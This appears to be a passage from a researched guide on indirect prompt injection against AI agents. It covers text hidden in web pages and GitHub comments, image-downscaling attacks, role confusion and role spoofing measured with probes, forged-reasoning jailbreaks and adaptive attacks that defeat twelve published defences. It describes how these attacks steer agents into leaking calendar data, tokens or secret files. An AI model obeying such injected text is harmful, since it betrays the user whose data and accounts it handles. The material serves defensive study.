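Web pages can hide text without unusual characters. A designer can match the text to the background, set it in a tiny font, place it far off the edge of the page or cover it with an image. PDFs allow similar tricks. The benchmark *CrackedPDFs* (2026) adds hidden instructions to every page of ordinary documents. The displayed pages look harmless, but the extracted text contains the instructions.

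In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two indexes of internet servers for known injection phrases. They confirmed 15,387 injections and classed 87% as invisible to visitors. Most were in places that browsers never display, such as comments in the source code and the headers a server sends with a page. When the team checked, 2,939 were still present in the page itself, and styling hid 2,703 of them. Many of the injections aim to disrupt AI scrapers, for example with requests for random numbers. Site operators wrote about four-fifths of those in the main web crawl.

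A harness can make this kind of attack more effective by simplifying the page. Many harnesses save tokens by extracting a page's words and discarding its code. This removes the styling that hid the injected words but keeps the words, so they look like any other text. Khodayari and colleagues gave 13 models 100 of the injected pages to summarise, in four formats. The models followed the injection in 3.9% of trials with plain text, 1.1% with either the page's code or a structured snapshot of the displayed page, and 0.2% with the server's full response. Small models followed 8.0% of the injections in plain text.

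The low rates for the longer formats are partly misleading. Over 20% of the trials with the page's code or the full response ended in an error because the input was too long for some models. The formats also don't contain the same injections, since text in a server's headers reaches the model only in the full response. The plain-text result is still a useful warning because that format had almost no errors and the most successful attacks.

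On GitHub, where programmers share code and report bugs, comments in the source text can also hide instructions from people. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, examined about 143 million bug reports, proposed changes and discussion comments and found 43 attacks hidden this way, or about one in 3.3 million items. One looked like an ordinary bug report about Google's Gemini CLI but contained a hidden instruction for the project's AI agent to expose an access token. More than half of the attacks were aimed at agents that sort reports, review code or run automated checks for a project.

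A page can also show the person something the model does not read. LayerX, a security company, built a page whose underlying text looked like video game fan fiction. People who opened it in a browser instead saw text encouraging them to take steps that would give an attacker control of their computer. In December 2025, LayerX asked eleven assistants whether the page was safe, and all of them said there was no security concern.

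### Images that change when the system shrinks them

Many systems shrink a large image before giving it to the model. Suppose a system reduces an image to an eighth of its width and height by keeping one pixel from each block of 64. An attacker who knows which pixels it keeps needs to change only those, which are less than 2% of the total. A person looking at the original sees mostly unchanged pixels, while the model receives a small image made entirely of the attacker's pixels.

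Lohn's *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) credits Xiao and colleagues with discovering this attack in 2017, when the usual target was image classifiers. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), from the security company Trail of Bits, describes using it to give instructions to AI assistants. The researchers uploaded a harmless-looking image to Gemini CLI, and the shrunken version contained instructions that led the agent to email the user's calendar data to an attacker. Gemini CLI was set to approve every tool call automatically and showed no preview of the shrunken image. The attack also worked on Google Assistant, Gemini's website, the AI agent Genspark and Vertex AI Studio, which displayed the original image while the model read the smaller one.

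Bicubic scaling is a common method that computes each new pixel from 16 nearby ones, giving some of them more weight than others. Trail of Bits therefore changed the pixels with the most weight. Before attacking a product, the researchers had to identify its scaling method by sending it test patterns, such as checkerboards, and studying the distortions.

*On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) traces the weakness to this unequal treatment of pixels and discusses a defence called area scaling, which averages all the pixels in a block. Area scaling doesn't stop every attack of this kind. In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) generated textured scenes, such as dense leaves or woven fabric, whose light and dark areas form words when the image is shrunk. In a separate test of defences,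 area scaling reduced the attack's success rate only from 68% to 67%.

These images depend on extreme shrinking. An attack counted as successful if a model missed the words in the 512-pixel image but read them in the smaller one. Averaged over four models, attacks succeeded for 58.75% of images at 64 pixels, 17.68% at 128 and 5.60% at 336. The test did not check whether people could see the words at full size. When Zhao and colleagues put the images on web pages, two agents took an action the attacker wanted in about 4% of trials, compared with about 2% for images from a simpler generator.

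Their own defence reads each image at several sizes and rejects it if words appear consistently in the small versions but not the large one. It reduced the attack's success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%, and from 42.5% to 15.0% after they adapted the attack to it. It rejected none of the 110 harmless images in the two tests, but it has to read every image ten times.

### Cleaning the input

A harness can delete invisible characters before the model or a person reads the text. One short filter removes the whole tag block. The main drawback is that a few emoji, such as the flags of England, Scotland and Wales, use tag characters and would turn into plain black flags.

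Zero-width characters are harder to remove safely because some ordinary text needs them. The zero-width joiner combines several emoji into one, such as a family, and some Indian scripts need it to form letters correctly. Persian uses the zero-width non-joiner inside ordinary words. Nakibly and Babo searched the introductory pages of two million GitHub projects for invisible characters and found them in 1,777. Almost all of the characters came from emoji, Persian or Arabic spelling, or copying and pasting. Only one project used them to give an instruction to a visitor's AI agent.

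*enclawed* (2026), a security layer for personal AI assistants, deletes both the joiner and the non-joiner, so it would damage such text. None of the five cleaning steps it describes removes tag characters. Short lists of forbidden characters are easy to get wrong in this way. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and formatting characters and found that 130 were invisible in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file. Graves suggests looking for the patterns that encodings produce. A run of 96 zero-width characters is abnormal, although a single non-joiner in a Persian word is normal.

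Deleting comments from GitHub text also works well against the known attacks. Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks against five models, and only GPT-5.6 Luna, a small, fast model, followed any of them. It followed eight with the comments in place and none once they were deleted. But two-thirds of the hidden messages to AI in their main sample were notes that projects had left for their own agents, and deleting every comment would remove those too. They recommend deleting hidden text written by outsiders and keeping what project members wrote, which a harness can do by checking GitHub's record of who wrote it.

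Another approach is to give the model only what a browser displays. That removes comments, off-screen text and tag characters, and it would have shown the assistants the dangerous version of LayerX's page. It also removes the image descriptions and button labels that web designers add for blind users, which an agent may need to operate the page. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026) lists these descriptions and labels among the places where attackers put instructions, so keeping them leaves the model exposed to those attacks.

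The harness also needs a rule for what counts as visible. Khodayari and colleagues classed text as hidden if its contrast with the background was below 4.5 to 1, the minimum in a common accessibility standard. Many people can read pale grey text below this limit, so a filter with the same rule would delete some legitimate text. If the harness uses a screenshot instead, the system may shrink the image.

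Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of image uploads instead of shrinking the images, which means rejecting some large ones. If a system changes an image, it should show the user the exact version the model receives. This helps only if someone looks at it, and an agent that runs on a schedule may have no one watching.

All of these measures target a difference between what a person sees and what the model reads. They would not remove the museum page's request if it were in ordinary black text among the ticket prices. A visitor could notice it there, but the user asked for a summary to avoid reading the page. Trail of Bits therefore considers limiting the model's actions to be the strongest defence, and recommends that no input be able to start a sensitive tool call without the user's explicit confirmation.

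## How models infer who is speaking

The museum page's forwarding request reaches the model in a tool message, after a header that names the browser. A model that tracked roles reliably could treat everything after that header as data, however the request was worded. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue that models infer the speaker mainly from cues that anyone can imitate, such as writing style. When text sounds like the user, the model gives it the user's authority, an error they call role confusion.

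Behaviour alone cannot establish who a model takes the speaker to be. A model that obeys a command on a web page may have mistaken the command for the user's, or may have recognised it as page text and obeyed anyway. Ye and colleagues therefore studied activations, the numbers a model computes internally at each token.

### Probes trained on identical text

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. A probe for roles that is trained on ordinary conversations could learn to detect style instead of role markers, because the two always match in that data. User messages have user markers and sound like requests, while reasoning has reasoning markers and sounds like analysis.

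Ye and colleagues removed this problem by keeping the text the same. They took 250 passages of general web text and placed each one in five roles (system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool), which made 1,250 training sequences per model. Because the same words appear in every role, only the markers can explain a difference in the activations. At each layer of the model, a logistic regression takes a token's activations, h, and gives a probability for each role. The user score of a token, for example, is

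Userness = P(user | h)

The researchers also had to control for position. In many templates the assistant's answer follows its reasoning, so a probe could learn that later tokens belong to the assistant. To prevent this, they put filler text of matching length in front of the other roles and left the filler out of the training data. They accepted a probe only if it also recognised the roles in real conversations, which were not used to train it.

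### Style against markers

The first test was a short conversation between a user and gpt-oss-20b about growing tomatoes. The model's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the correct markers and 83% with every marker removed. When the researchers put the whole conversation inside one user message, the reasoning still scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text. A probe that had learned only the effect of markers gave almost the same result whether the marker was right, missing or wrong. Ye and colleagues conclude that reasoning markers and a reasoning style shift the activations in the same direction, and that the style shifts them further.

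The researchers then put all the text of 200 conversations inside tool markers and tested four models on it. The same thing happens when a web page contains a command written in a user's style. The table shows the average scores for the users' text.

| Model | User score, user markers | User score, tool markers | Tool score, tool markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
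| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

If the markers determined the role, the user score inside tool markers would be close to 0% and the tool score close to 100%. The markers do have some effect, and on gpt-oss-20b they lowered the user score by 12 points.

Position is another cue. On gpt-oss-20b, text at the very start of the context scored nearly 100% as system text even without a system marker, while a real system message placed 100 tokens in scored about 5%.

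### Role scores and successful attacks

To test whether role confusion matters for security, Ye and colleagues wrote forged reasoning, text that imitates a model's own reasoning and argues for complying with a harmful request. Six OpenAI models complied with at most 4% of harmful requests when these were sent alone or with standard jailbreaks, but with about 60% when the user's message included forged reasoning.

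The forgeries' success depended much more on their wording than on the quality of their argument. Absurd justifications worked 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%. When another model rewrote the forgeries in ordinary prose but kept their argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. On gpt-oss-20b, their average reasoning score fell from 79% to 29%. The model's genuine reasoning averaged 68%, lower than the original forgeries.

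These results date from late 2025. In a later write-up, Ye and colleagues note that the leading closed models now mostly resist forged reasoning. They suspect that these models have learned to rely less on any text that resembles reasoning, including their own, which would make a model's written reasoning a worse guide to what it does next.

Ordinary injections imitate the user. Users have no uniform style to remove, so the researchers instead varied the wrapper around one fixed command, which told the agent to upload a file of secrets. Some of the 212 wrappers were plain statements that the text came from the user. Others imitated the markers of other models, named a tool, or gave no role. In 1,000 trials, a gpt-oss-20b agent summarised web pages containing the wrapped command. The researchers measured the user score on the command's text only, excluding the wrapper's. The agent uploaded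 the file in 2% of the trials with the lowest scores and 70% of those with the highest.

Ye and colleagues fitted a regression that controlled for the role each wrapper named, because wrappers that name the user could be better attacks for some other reason. The user score still predicted success. The score runs from 0 to 1 and its coefficient was 6.01, so a score 10 percentage points higher multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8 (e^0.601). This would raise a 20% chance of success to about 31%.

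### A correct rule that models could follow

The chat template already offers a reliable way to identify the speaker. If the server prevents outside text from being encoded as reserved tokens, the model only needs to find the last reserved start marker and read the role that follows it. A model using this rule would ignore any "user" label or imitation marker in the museum page's text and read the role from the browser's header.

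Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, prove that a transformer with two layers and one attention head in each can follow this rule. Modern language models are far larger. But with different weights, the same small network can also judge the role by the words, or trust any start marker, real or imitated. The proof identifies when each rule fails:

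| Rule | Ordinary conversation | Misleading words | Imitation markers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge by the words | correct | fooled | correct | fooled |
| Trust any start marker | correct | correct | fooled | fooled |
| Trust only reserved start markers | correct | correct | correct | correct |

(The results for judging by the words hold with high probability, because a short message may happen to contain unrepresentative words.)

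The first column shows why ordinary training may not produce the correct rule. In the proof, a parameter called η sets how much imitation markers count, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as real ones). If a conversation contains no imitation markers, η is multiplied by zero and doesn't affect the network's output. Training on such conversations therefore does not favor the correct rule over the one that trusts imitations.

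Edelman and colleagues tested which cues real models use by asking them whether a quoted snippet came from a tool result. To make the words misleading, they merged several real messages into one, so that a user's request might sit unmarked inside a tool result. To make the structure misleading, they surrounded random web text with imitation markers. The words hardly ever fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but it failed on the imitation markers, whereas the words fooled GPT-5.4 more often than the markers did. The answers also depended on how the researchers phrased the question, so the results are better evidence that models combine cues than of how much any one model relies on each.

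### How close a forged user comes to a real one

Edelman and colleagues use the term role spoofing for an attack that impersonates the user. Their strongest version combines both kinds of cue. It uses ordinary tokens to imitate the end of the tool result, then a reply from the model, then a new message from the user.

They tested the attack on six hosted models in AgentDojo's simulated office. The attack's success rate alone would have been hard to interpret, because a model may refuse a task no matter who asks. So in a control condition, the real user made the same request after the agent had finished the first task. Dividing the attack's success rate by the control's shows how much of a real user's authority the forged user gets.

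| Model | Control (real user) | Injection (forged user) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% | 103.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% | 96.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% | 92.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% | 65.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% | 63.1% |

Gemini 3 Pro carried out 66.6% of the tasks for the real user and 61.7% for the forged one, a forged-to-real ratio of 92.6%. Claude Opus 5 has a lower injection rate, at 29.7%, but it did no more of the tasks for the real user, so the low rate reflects its reluctance to do these tasks rather than an ability to spot the forgery. Its ratio is slightly over 100%, but the excess is within the margin of error.

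The attacker in this test had more freedom than many real attackers, because Edelman and colleagues inserted text into tool results without escaping any characters. AgentDojo normally puts results into YAML, a structured format that escapes some characters. With YAML, the ratio for GPT-5.4 was still 86.6%, but the attack did not work on Claude Opus 5. With JSON, where line breaks and quotation marks were escaped, the ratios were 82.6% for GPT-5.4 and 83.6% for Claude Opus 5. Escaping therefore did not reliably stop the attack, though an attacker may need to adapt to the tool's format.

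In a second test, the researchers used 24 tasks, written by Claude Opus 5, that could serve as either the user's request or the attacker's. The forged user succeeded at least 98.5% of the time on five of the six models, and 72.5% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini's ratio of 96.3% in the simulated office suggests that its resistance was specific to this second test.

### Style alone or a mixture

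Edelman and colleagues describe Ye and colleagues as claiming, in an earlier study, that models determine roles from style alone. This slightly overstates the claim, because Ye and colleagues also count position and plain statements about the source as cues. The two teams disagree more about how much the structure around a message matters.

Several results suggest that role markers matter a lot when a model infers who is speaking. In the token experiment led by Yan Zhan, re-encoding a forged message's markers was enough to weaken the attack sharply on three of the four model families. In the forged-reasoning experiment, once the forgeries had lost their distinctive style, they scored 63% as user text, the role their markers indicated. Genuine markers seem to have more influence when the wording does not point strongly to another role.

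To separate the cues, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 open-weight models harmless, conflicting instructions, such as two ways of capitalising the same field name, and varied only how each instruction arrived. They scored nearly 1.9 million replies with ordinary code. Most of the Qwen 3 models' replies followed whichever message came later. The gpt-oss models, when they acted at all, mostly followed the developer's message. The wording was the same for both families, so style alone cannot explain the difference.

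The study also found that a written label can influence a model more than a real role does. The researchers put an operator's policy first in the conversation, either in a genuine system or developer message or as labelled text in a user message. When the policy conflicted with another instruction in tasks that involved choosing a tool or writing a file, every model followed it less often from the genuine message than from the labelled text, by 6 to 49 points. This measures which instruction a model follows, not which role it assigns to the text, but the result is hard to explain by any single cue. A mixture of cues that varies between models fits the evidence better.

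### Misperception or disobedience

Suppose the museum agent forwards the email. Better role tracking would have prevented the mistake if the agent took the sentence for the user's, but not if it registered the sentence as part of the page and acted on it anyway. Ye and colleagues argue that the model misperceives who is speaking. Their main evidence is that the role scores predict an attack's success before the model has written anything.

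Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, independently found a similar link in two newer models. They adapted the role probes to measure how much injected text resembled a system message, and compared 2,000 attacks per model with 1,000 harmless prompts. They report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On a Qwen3.6 model, AUROC was 0.822 for successful attacks and 0.631 for failed ones. On a Gemma 4 model, it was 0.802 and 0.757.

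Other evidence points to disobedience. Gupta and Tembey cite a study by Dong and colleagues of 634 turns in which a probe correctly flagged an injection in what Qwen3-8B had just read. In 47.0% of those turns, the model explicitly recognised the risk and still failed to defend against it. However, recognising a risk is not quite the same as knowing that the text came from a tool.

In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B followed the system message in only 10% of conflicts between system and user instructions. When both instructions were in a single user message, it followed the first one 29 percentage points more often than it had followed the system message. The model may register the system role and give it less weight, but the gap might also come from the extra message boundary. Laddha and colleagues found that models followed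 the first of two conflicting lines 20 to 61 percentage points less often when the lines were split across two messages instead of sharing one. They tested other model families, and neither study measured the effect of the message boundary alone on Llama.

A probe's score could predict whether an attack succeeds without measuring anything the model acts on. Mogford, a professional red-teamer, repeated the forged-reasoning experiment on gpt-oss-20b with 16 harmful requests and found the same main effects, then tested for a causal effect by changing the activations directly. Pushing them along the probe's reasoning direction barely changed how often the attack worked. But pushing them along a direction chosen specifically to separate compliance from refusal also made little difference, so the method may have been too weak to show anything.

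Mogford then replaced the activations of successful forgeries with those of their rewritten versions. The success rate fell from 75% to 25%, but random changes of the same size lowered it just as much. Neither test settles whether role confusion causes models to comply with forged reasoning, and neither covered commands that imitate a user.

In reply, Charles Ye agreed that the probe's direction measures role confusion and does not cause it. His causal argument rests on the wrapper experiment, which kept the command the same and changed only the role claimed for it. By his reasoning, anything that raised both the user score and the success rate must be the perceived role or part of it. This is reasonable but not conclusive, because a wrapper that makes a command look like a record of an earlier tool call might lower the user score and, separately, suggest that the job is already done.

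Results from Balp-Straffon and colleagues suggest caution in interpreting failed interventions of this kind. They looked for a direction that would make Llama-3.1-8B follow the system message more often in four conflicts. The direction that best separated the two outcomes raised compliance only from 13.2% to 15.6%, while the average of the directions from four less accurate probes raised it to 53.0%. A direction that predicts the model's behavior very well can therefore have little effect when used to change it, even if another direction in the same layer works.

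The evidence supports misperception as one cause of successful injections, but not as the only one, and it comes from a narrow range of models. Ye and colleagues ran their probes on four models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the rise from 2% to 70% comes from gpt-oss-20b alone. They add in a later write-up that gpt-oss-20b separates its roles unusually well, and that a linear probe can less often distinguish the reasoning role clearly in other models. The AgentDojo attacks show that newer hosted models can be fooled too, but those tests recorded only what the models did, and outsiders cannot probe a model without access to its activations.

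### A detector trained on random text

Defenders have a ground truth for detecting role spoofing that they lack for most attacks, because the software that builds the context writes the role markers and so has a record of every message's true role. If the software could also detect which role the model had assigned to a passage, it could compare the two and flag any mismatch without judging whether the passage was malicious. Ye and colleagues suggested using their probes for this but did not test it.

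Edelman and colleagues first tried asking the model who had sent a passage. This caught all 1,000 injections on Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B. But when the attacker's text told the model to attribute everything to a tool, it caught almost none on Gemma and 25% on Qwen. The method also requires an extra question for each passage, which takes a lot of compute.

They then trained a linear probe to tell tool text from user and assistant text. The training conversations had genuine markers and a realistic order of turns, but random tokens in place of words, so the text did not indicate its role. The probe reads the activations of all the model's layers at once and scores every token in a tool result. If a single token looks too much like user or assistant text, the whole result is flagged. An attacker therefore cannot lower the score by padding the injection with harmless text.

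The main change from the original design was to train the new probe on whole conversations instead of single messages. On both models, it caught over 99% of the test injections, including those that told the model to lie about their source, and raised no false alarms. Probes closer to the original design did worse, even with the best of over 100 settings the researchers tried, and so did probes trained directly on examples of injections. Gupta and Tembey also found that the original design was a weak general detector, with an overall AUROC of 0.707 on Qwen3.6 and 0.770 on Gemma 4.

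The clean test data included simulated office work, in which an agent reads ordinary emails from people. If a human writing style were enough to make text register as the user's, many of those emails should have set off false alarms, but the rate of false alarms was low. Either the new probe measures something narrower than the old one, or these models rely less on style than the four that Ye and colleagues studied.

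The "no false alarms" result is based on clean data from about 2,150 runs. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, zero errors in that many independent trials is compatible with a true rate of up to three in 2,150, or about one in 700. At that rate, an agent service with a million runs a day would have about 1,400 false alarms a day. Real traffic is also more varied than the test data.

The test also counted only injections that had worked on the model at least once in eight attempts. That is sensible for a tool meant to catch dangerous cases, but the 99% does not apply to all injections. The researchers do not report an attack tuned against the probe. An attacker with a copy of an open-weight model could search for wording that the model follows and the probe misses.

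The probe needs the model's activations, so only the party running the model can install it. A harness that uses a hosted model has to rely on the provider to do this. The probe also detects only role spoofing, and the museum page's request is not disguised as a message from the user. If the model correctly identifies the request as page text and forwards the email anyway, the probe will find no mismatch.

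## Teaching models which text to obey: twelve defences tested

A probe can only detect the mistake after the model has mistaken a page's text for the user's. Developers have also tried to prevent the mistake by giving the model clearer information about where text came from and training it to act on that information. The published attack success rates for many of these methods are close to zero. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of twelve published defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

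### Ways to convey the source

In 2024, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI proposed the instruction hierarchy, which keeps the chat template and trains the model to follow a ranking of roles like harmony's. If a training example has a command planted in a tool result, the target is the answer the model would have given without the command. After many such examples, the model should associate each role marker with a level of authority. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b this way. The ranking only helps if the model identifies the role correctly, and the role probes showed that a user's style can outweigh the markers in that model.

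Spotlighting, which Hines and colleagues at Microsoft published the same year, needs no training. The harness alters the outside text, and the model is instructed not to obey text altered this way. The lightest version puts delimiters around the text. Another puts a special character between the words, so the museum page might read "Tickets^cost^nine^euros". A third encodes the whole text, and the model has to decode it. A related method, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the outside text.

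StruQ, by Chen, Piet and colleagues, combines a prompt format with fine-tuning. The harness puts the instruction and the data in separate fields, marks the fields with reserved tokens and deletes any copies of those markers from the data. The developers then fine-tune the model to answer the real instruction on examples whose data contains a planted command. SecAlign, from an overlapping team, uses two answers to each example, one that does the user's task and one that follows the planted command. Training raises the probability of the first relative to the second. In 2025, Meta-SecAlign extended the method to agents and gave tool results their own role.

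Role embeddings attach the signal to every token instead of marking the edges of a message. The harness sends a role along with each token ID, and the model adds a learned vector for that role to the token's usual vector:

x = e(token) + s(role)

The word "forward" then has one vector in a user message and another in a tool result. ASIDE, which Zverev and colleagues proposed in 2025, instead rotates the vectors of data tokens by 90 degrees. It rotates the numbers in pairs, so (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). An attacker cannot produce the rotation by typing text, and the signal is as strong on the last word of a long page as on the first. But the model still has to learn what the signal means, and it could represent "forward the email" as data and still follow the instruction. Neither method was among the twelve that Nasr and colleagues attacked.

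A more thorough design gives instructions and data separate input streams. One part of the network processes the data, another processes the instructions, and the part that generates the reply uses both. No text in one stream can end that stream and start the other. But the data still has to shape the reply, so it can influence what the agent does.

### What an unguessable delimiter can do

Developers often suggest improving spotlighting with a random delimiter. For each request, the harness generates a new string of 32 random hexadecimal characters, puts one copy before the museum page and one after it, and tells the model that everything in between is data.

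This does prevent an exact forgery. The string has 2^128 possible values, about 3.4 × 10^38, and the page's author wrote the page before the harness chose one. Even a page with a million guesses would have only about a 3 in 10^33 chance of containing the right string. The harness can also search the page for the string and pick another if it finds a match.

Email programs separate attachments in a similar way. The sender picks a boundary string, and the receiving program compares each line with it, character by character. It treats a line that almost matches as part of the attachment. The program has no other rule for where an attachment ends, so an attacker can't end one without producing the string.

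A language model does not run that comparison. It may react to a different random-looking string followed by a statement that the data has ended, much as Qwen3-8B followed forged role markers spelled out in ordinary tokens. More importantly, an attacker has no need to end the data block. The museum page's request can stay inside it, correctly fenced, and the outcome then depends on how much weight the model gives the developer's rule. If f is the chance of an exact forgery, the attack succeeds with probability

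P = f × P(obeys after a forgery) + (1 − f) × P(obeys inside the fence)

The random string makes f practically zero, so only P(obeys inside the fence) remains. If that is 28%, the rate for one fixed attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro with spotlighting, a longer random string would not lower it.

The published attack that beat spotlighting on Gemini 2.5 Pro presents an email as a security notification that has to go out before anyone sees a list of participants, and contains no imitation delimiter. Forged chat templates, which imitate a different boundary, can also get past spotlighting. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that they hijacked Qwen3-4B in 46.19% of cases with no defence and 45.71% with spotlighting, although on Llama-3.1-8B the rate fell from 30.48% to 19.29%.

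A random delimiter is still worth using because it adds almost no overhead and lets ordinary software, such as a log viewer, find exactly where the outside text begins and ends.

### What the attackers could do

The twelve defences fall into four groups:

- Prompting: spotlighting, prompt sandwiching and RPO, which searches automatically for a protective prompt.
- Training: StruQ, Meta-SecAlign and Circuit Breakers.
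- Filters: Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor, which classify text as safe or unsafe.
- Secrets: Data Sentinel and MELON, which run a hidden test on the outside text.

RPO and Circuit Breakers are meant to stop jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. The other ten faced prompt injections.

Every attack repeatedly proposed a text, scored the result, selected the best attempts and updated its method. In the reinforcement learning version, the attacker was a language model without safety training that received the methods section of the paper on the defence it faced. It had five tries per session to improve a text, and Nasr and colleagues ran 32 sessions for each case, updating the attacker's weights as they went. In the search version, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote new candidates based on earlier ones and their scores, with up to 800 queries to the target. Against filters,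 it also received the filter's confidence score. For RPO, the team also used a gradient method, which needs access to the model's internals.

More than 500 people also took part in a contest with $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but the organisers hid the models' names and whether a defence was active.

These conditions are generous to the attacker. The page's author in the museum example cannot watch a visitor's agent fail and then revise the page 800 times for that visitor. An attacker can practise on another copy of the same product, but must still guess what the visitor will ask. Nasr and colleagues' search optimised each text for one known user task, and one attack on MELON names that task. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes a harder test for the attacker, in which a single injection has to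 work across many conversations the attacker has not seen.

Nasr and colleagues defend the generous conditions they gave attackers as standard practice in security, where a test should measure the strength of the defence and not the limits of the attacker's resources. Their point is strongest for defences whose developers had reported near-zero attack success rates, because those rates came from tests that used fixed attack texts or search methods not adapted to the defence.

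### Before and after adaptation

The table covers the seven add-on defences that the team tested on 80 AgentDojo cases. "Fixed" is the benchmark's standard attack text and "adaptive" is the search attack. The last column shows how many ordinary user tasks Gemini 2.5 Pro completed with each defence in place.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive | User tasks completed (Gemini) |
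|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

In the first row, the fixed text never worked on GPT-5 Mini even without a defence, so any defence tested against it on that model would have got a perfect score. The adaptive attack succeeded in 75% of the same cases.

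PIGuard held up best on Gemini, but Gemini completed only about half as many user tasks with it as without it. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defences add no robustness. Their results for GPT-5 Mini are less clear-cut, since spotlighting reduced the adaptive rate from 75% to 47%, or by about 22 of the 80 cases. They expect a larger budget would bring the rate back up. Each case had only one search run, and they report that results vary a lot between runs.

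Training was not much more effective. Meta-SecAlign's developers had reported an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, and the search attack raised it to 96%. Against Llama-3.3-70B, the model it builds on, the rate was 100%. The training did slow the search down, with the median successful attack taking 37 queries instead of 14. Against StruQ, the attacker only had to make the model print a chosen phrase, and it succeeded in every case. StruQ deletes reserved markers, but this doesn't stop an attacker from imitating a system message in ordinary words, as most of the attack texts did. For the two jailbreak defences, the highest attack success rates were 98% for RPO and 100% for Circuit Breakers.

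MELON is one of the defences that rely on a secret. It runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with one to summarise the tool results. If both runs make the same tool call, the call probably came from the outside text, so MELON blocks it. On Llama-3.3-70B, the search beat MELON in 76% of cases without information about its design. An attacker that knew the design reached 95% by using commands that apply only if the current task is not a summary.

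Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the outside text, and rejects the text if the model fails. The attacker wrote texts that passed this check and then changed the user's task from judging a review's sentiment to detecting spam.

The attack success rates can't be used to rank the twelve defences, because success meant triggering a tool call in some tests and getting the model to print a phrase or change its task in others. The team also checked the attacks by hand, since automatic scores can mislead. Against StruQ, for instance, the attacker had learned to raise its score just by repeating the target phrase.

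The human contestants beat every challenge. On the 29 scenarios that both the contestants and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded in every one, while the search succeeded in 69%. Comparing hundreds of people with one search run favours the people, but the best individual who tried all 29 still succeeded in 75%. On some models, the contestants' submissions succeeded more often with a defence than without it. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, the success rate was 28.8% without spotlighting and 43.7% with it. This is weak evidence that spotlighting backfires, because it comes from a single scenario and depends on who submitted what.

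### More attacks, but the same trick

StruQ and the SecAlign methods train on planted commands written by people or taken from templates. Developers have since turned to automated attackers that find injections against the model being trained. Google DeepMind (2025) fine-tuned Gemini on such attacks, training it to give the correct response to the user's request. In November 2026, He and colleagues reported that a better attacker may not supply better training data.

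He and colleagues compared two automated attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. They then trained copies of the model on each collection, using supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which copies recorded good behaviour, and reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards the agent's own successful attempts. They tested the trained copies against three new attacks on 40 AgentDojo cases. They did the same with Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows how many of the 40 cases the most successful of the three attacks hijacked, and includes results for their own attacker, PIPETTE.

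| Model and training | RL-Hammer's injections | PISmith's injections | PIPETTE's injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, RL | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, SFT | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RL | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's larger collection produced the weaker agent in three of the four comparisons, but only the first difference is large, and the others amount to one or two cases. Both agents in each comparison were trained, so the results do not show that training on PISmith's attacks is worse than no training. PIPETTE's collection was the largest, with 8,299 injections for Qwen3-4B, and gave the best results, so size itself is not the problem.

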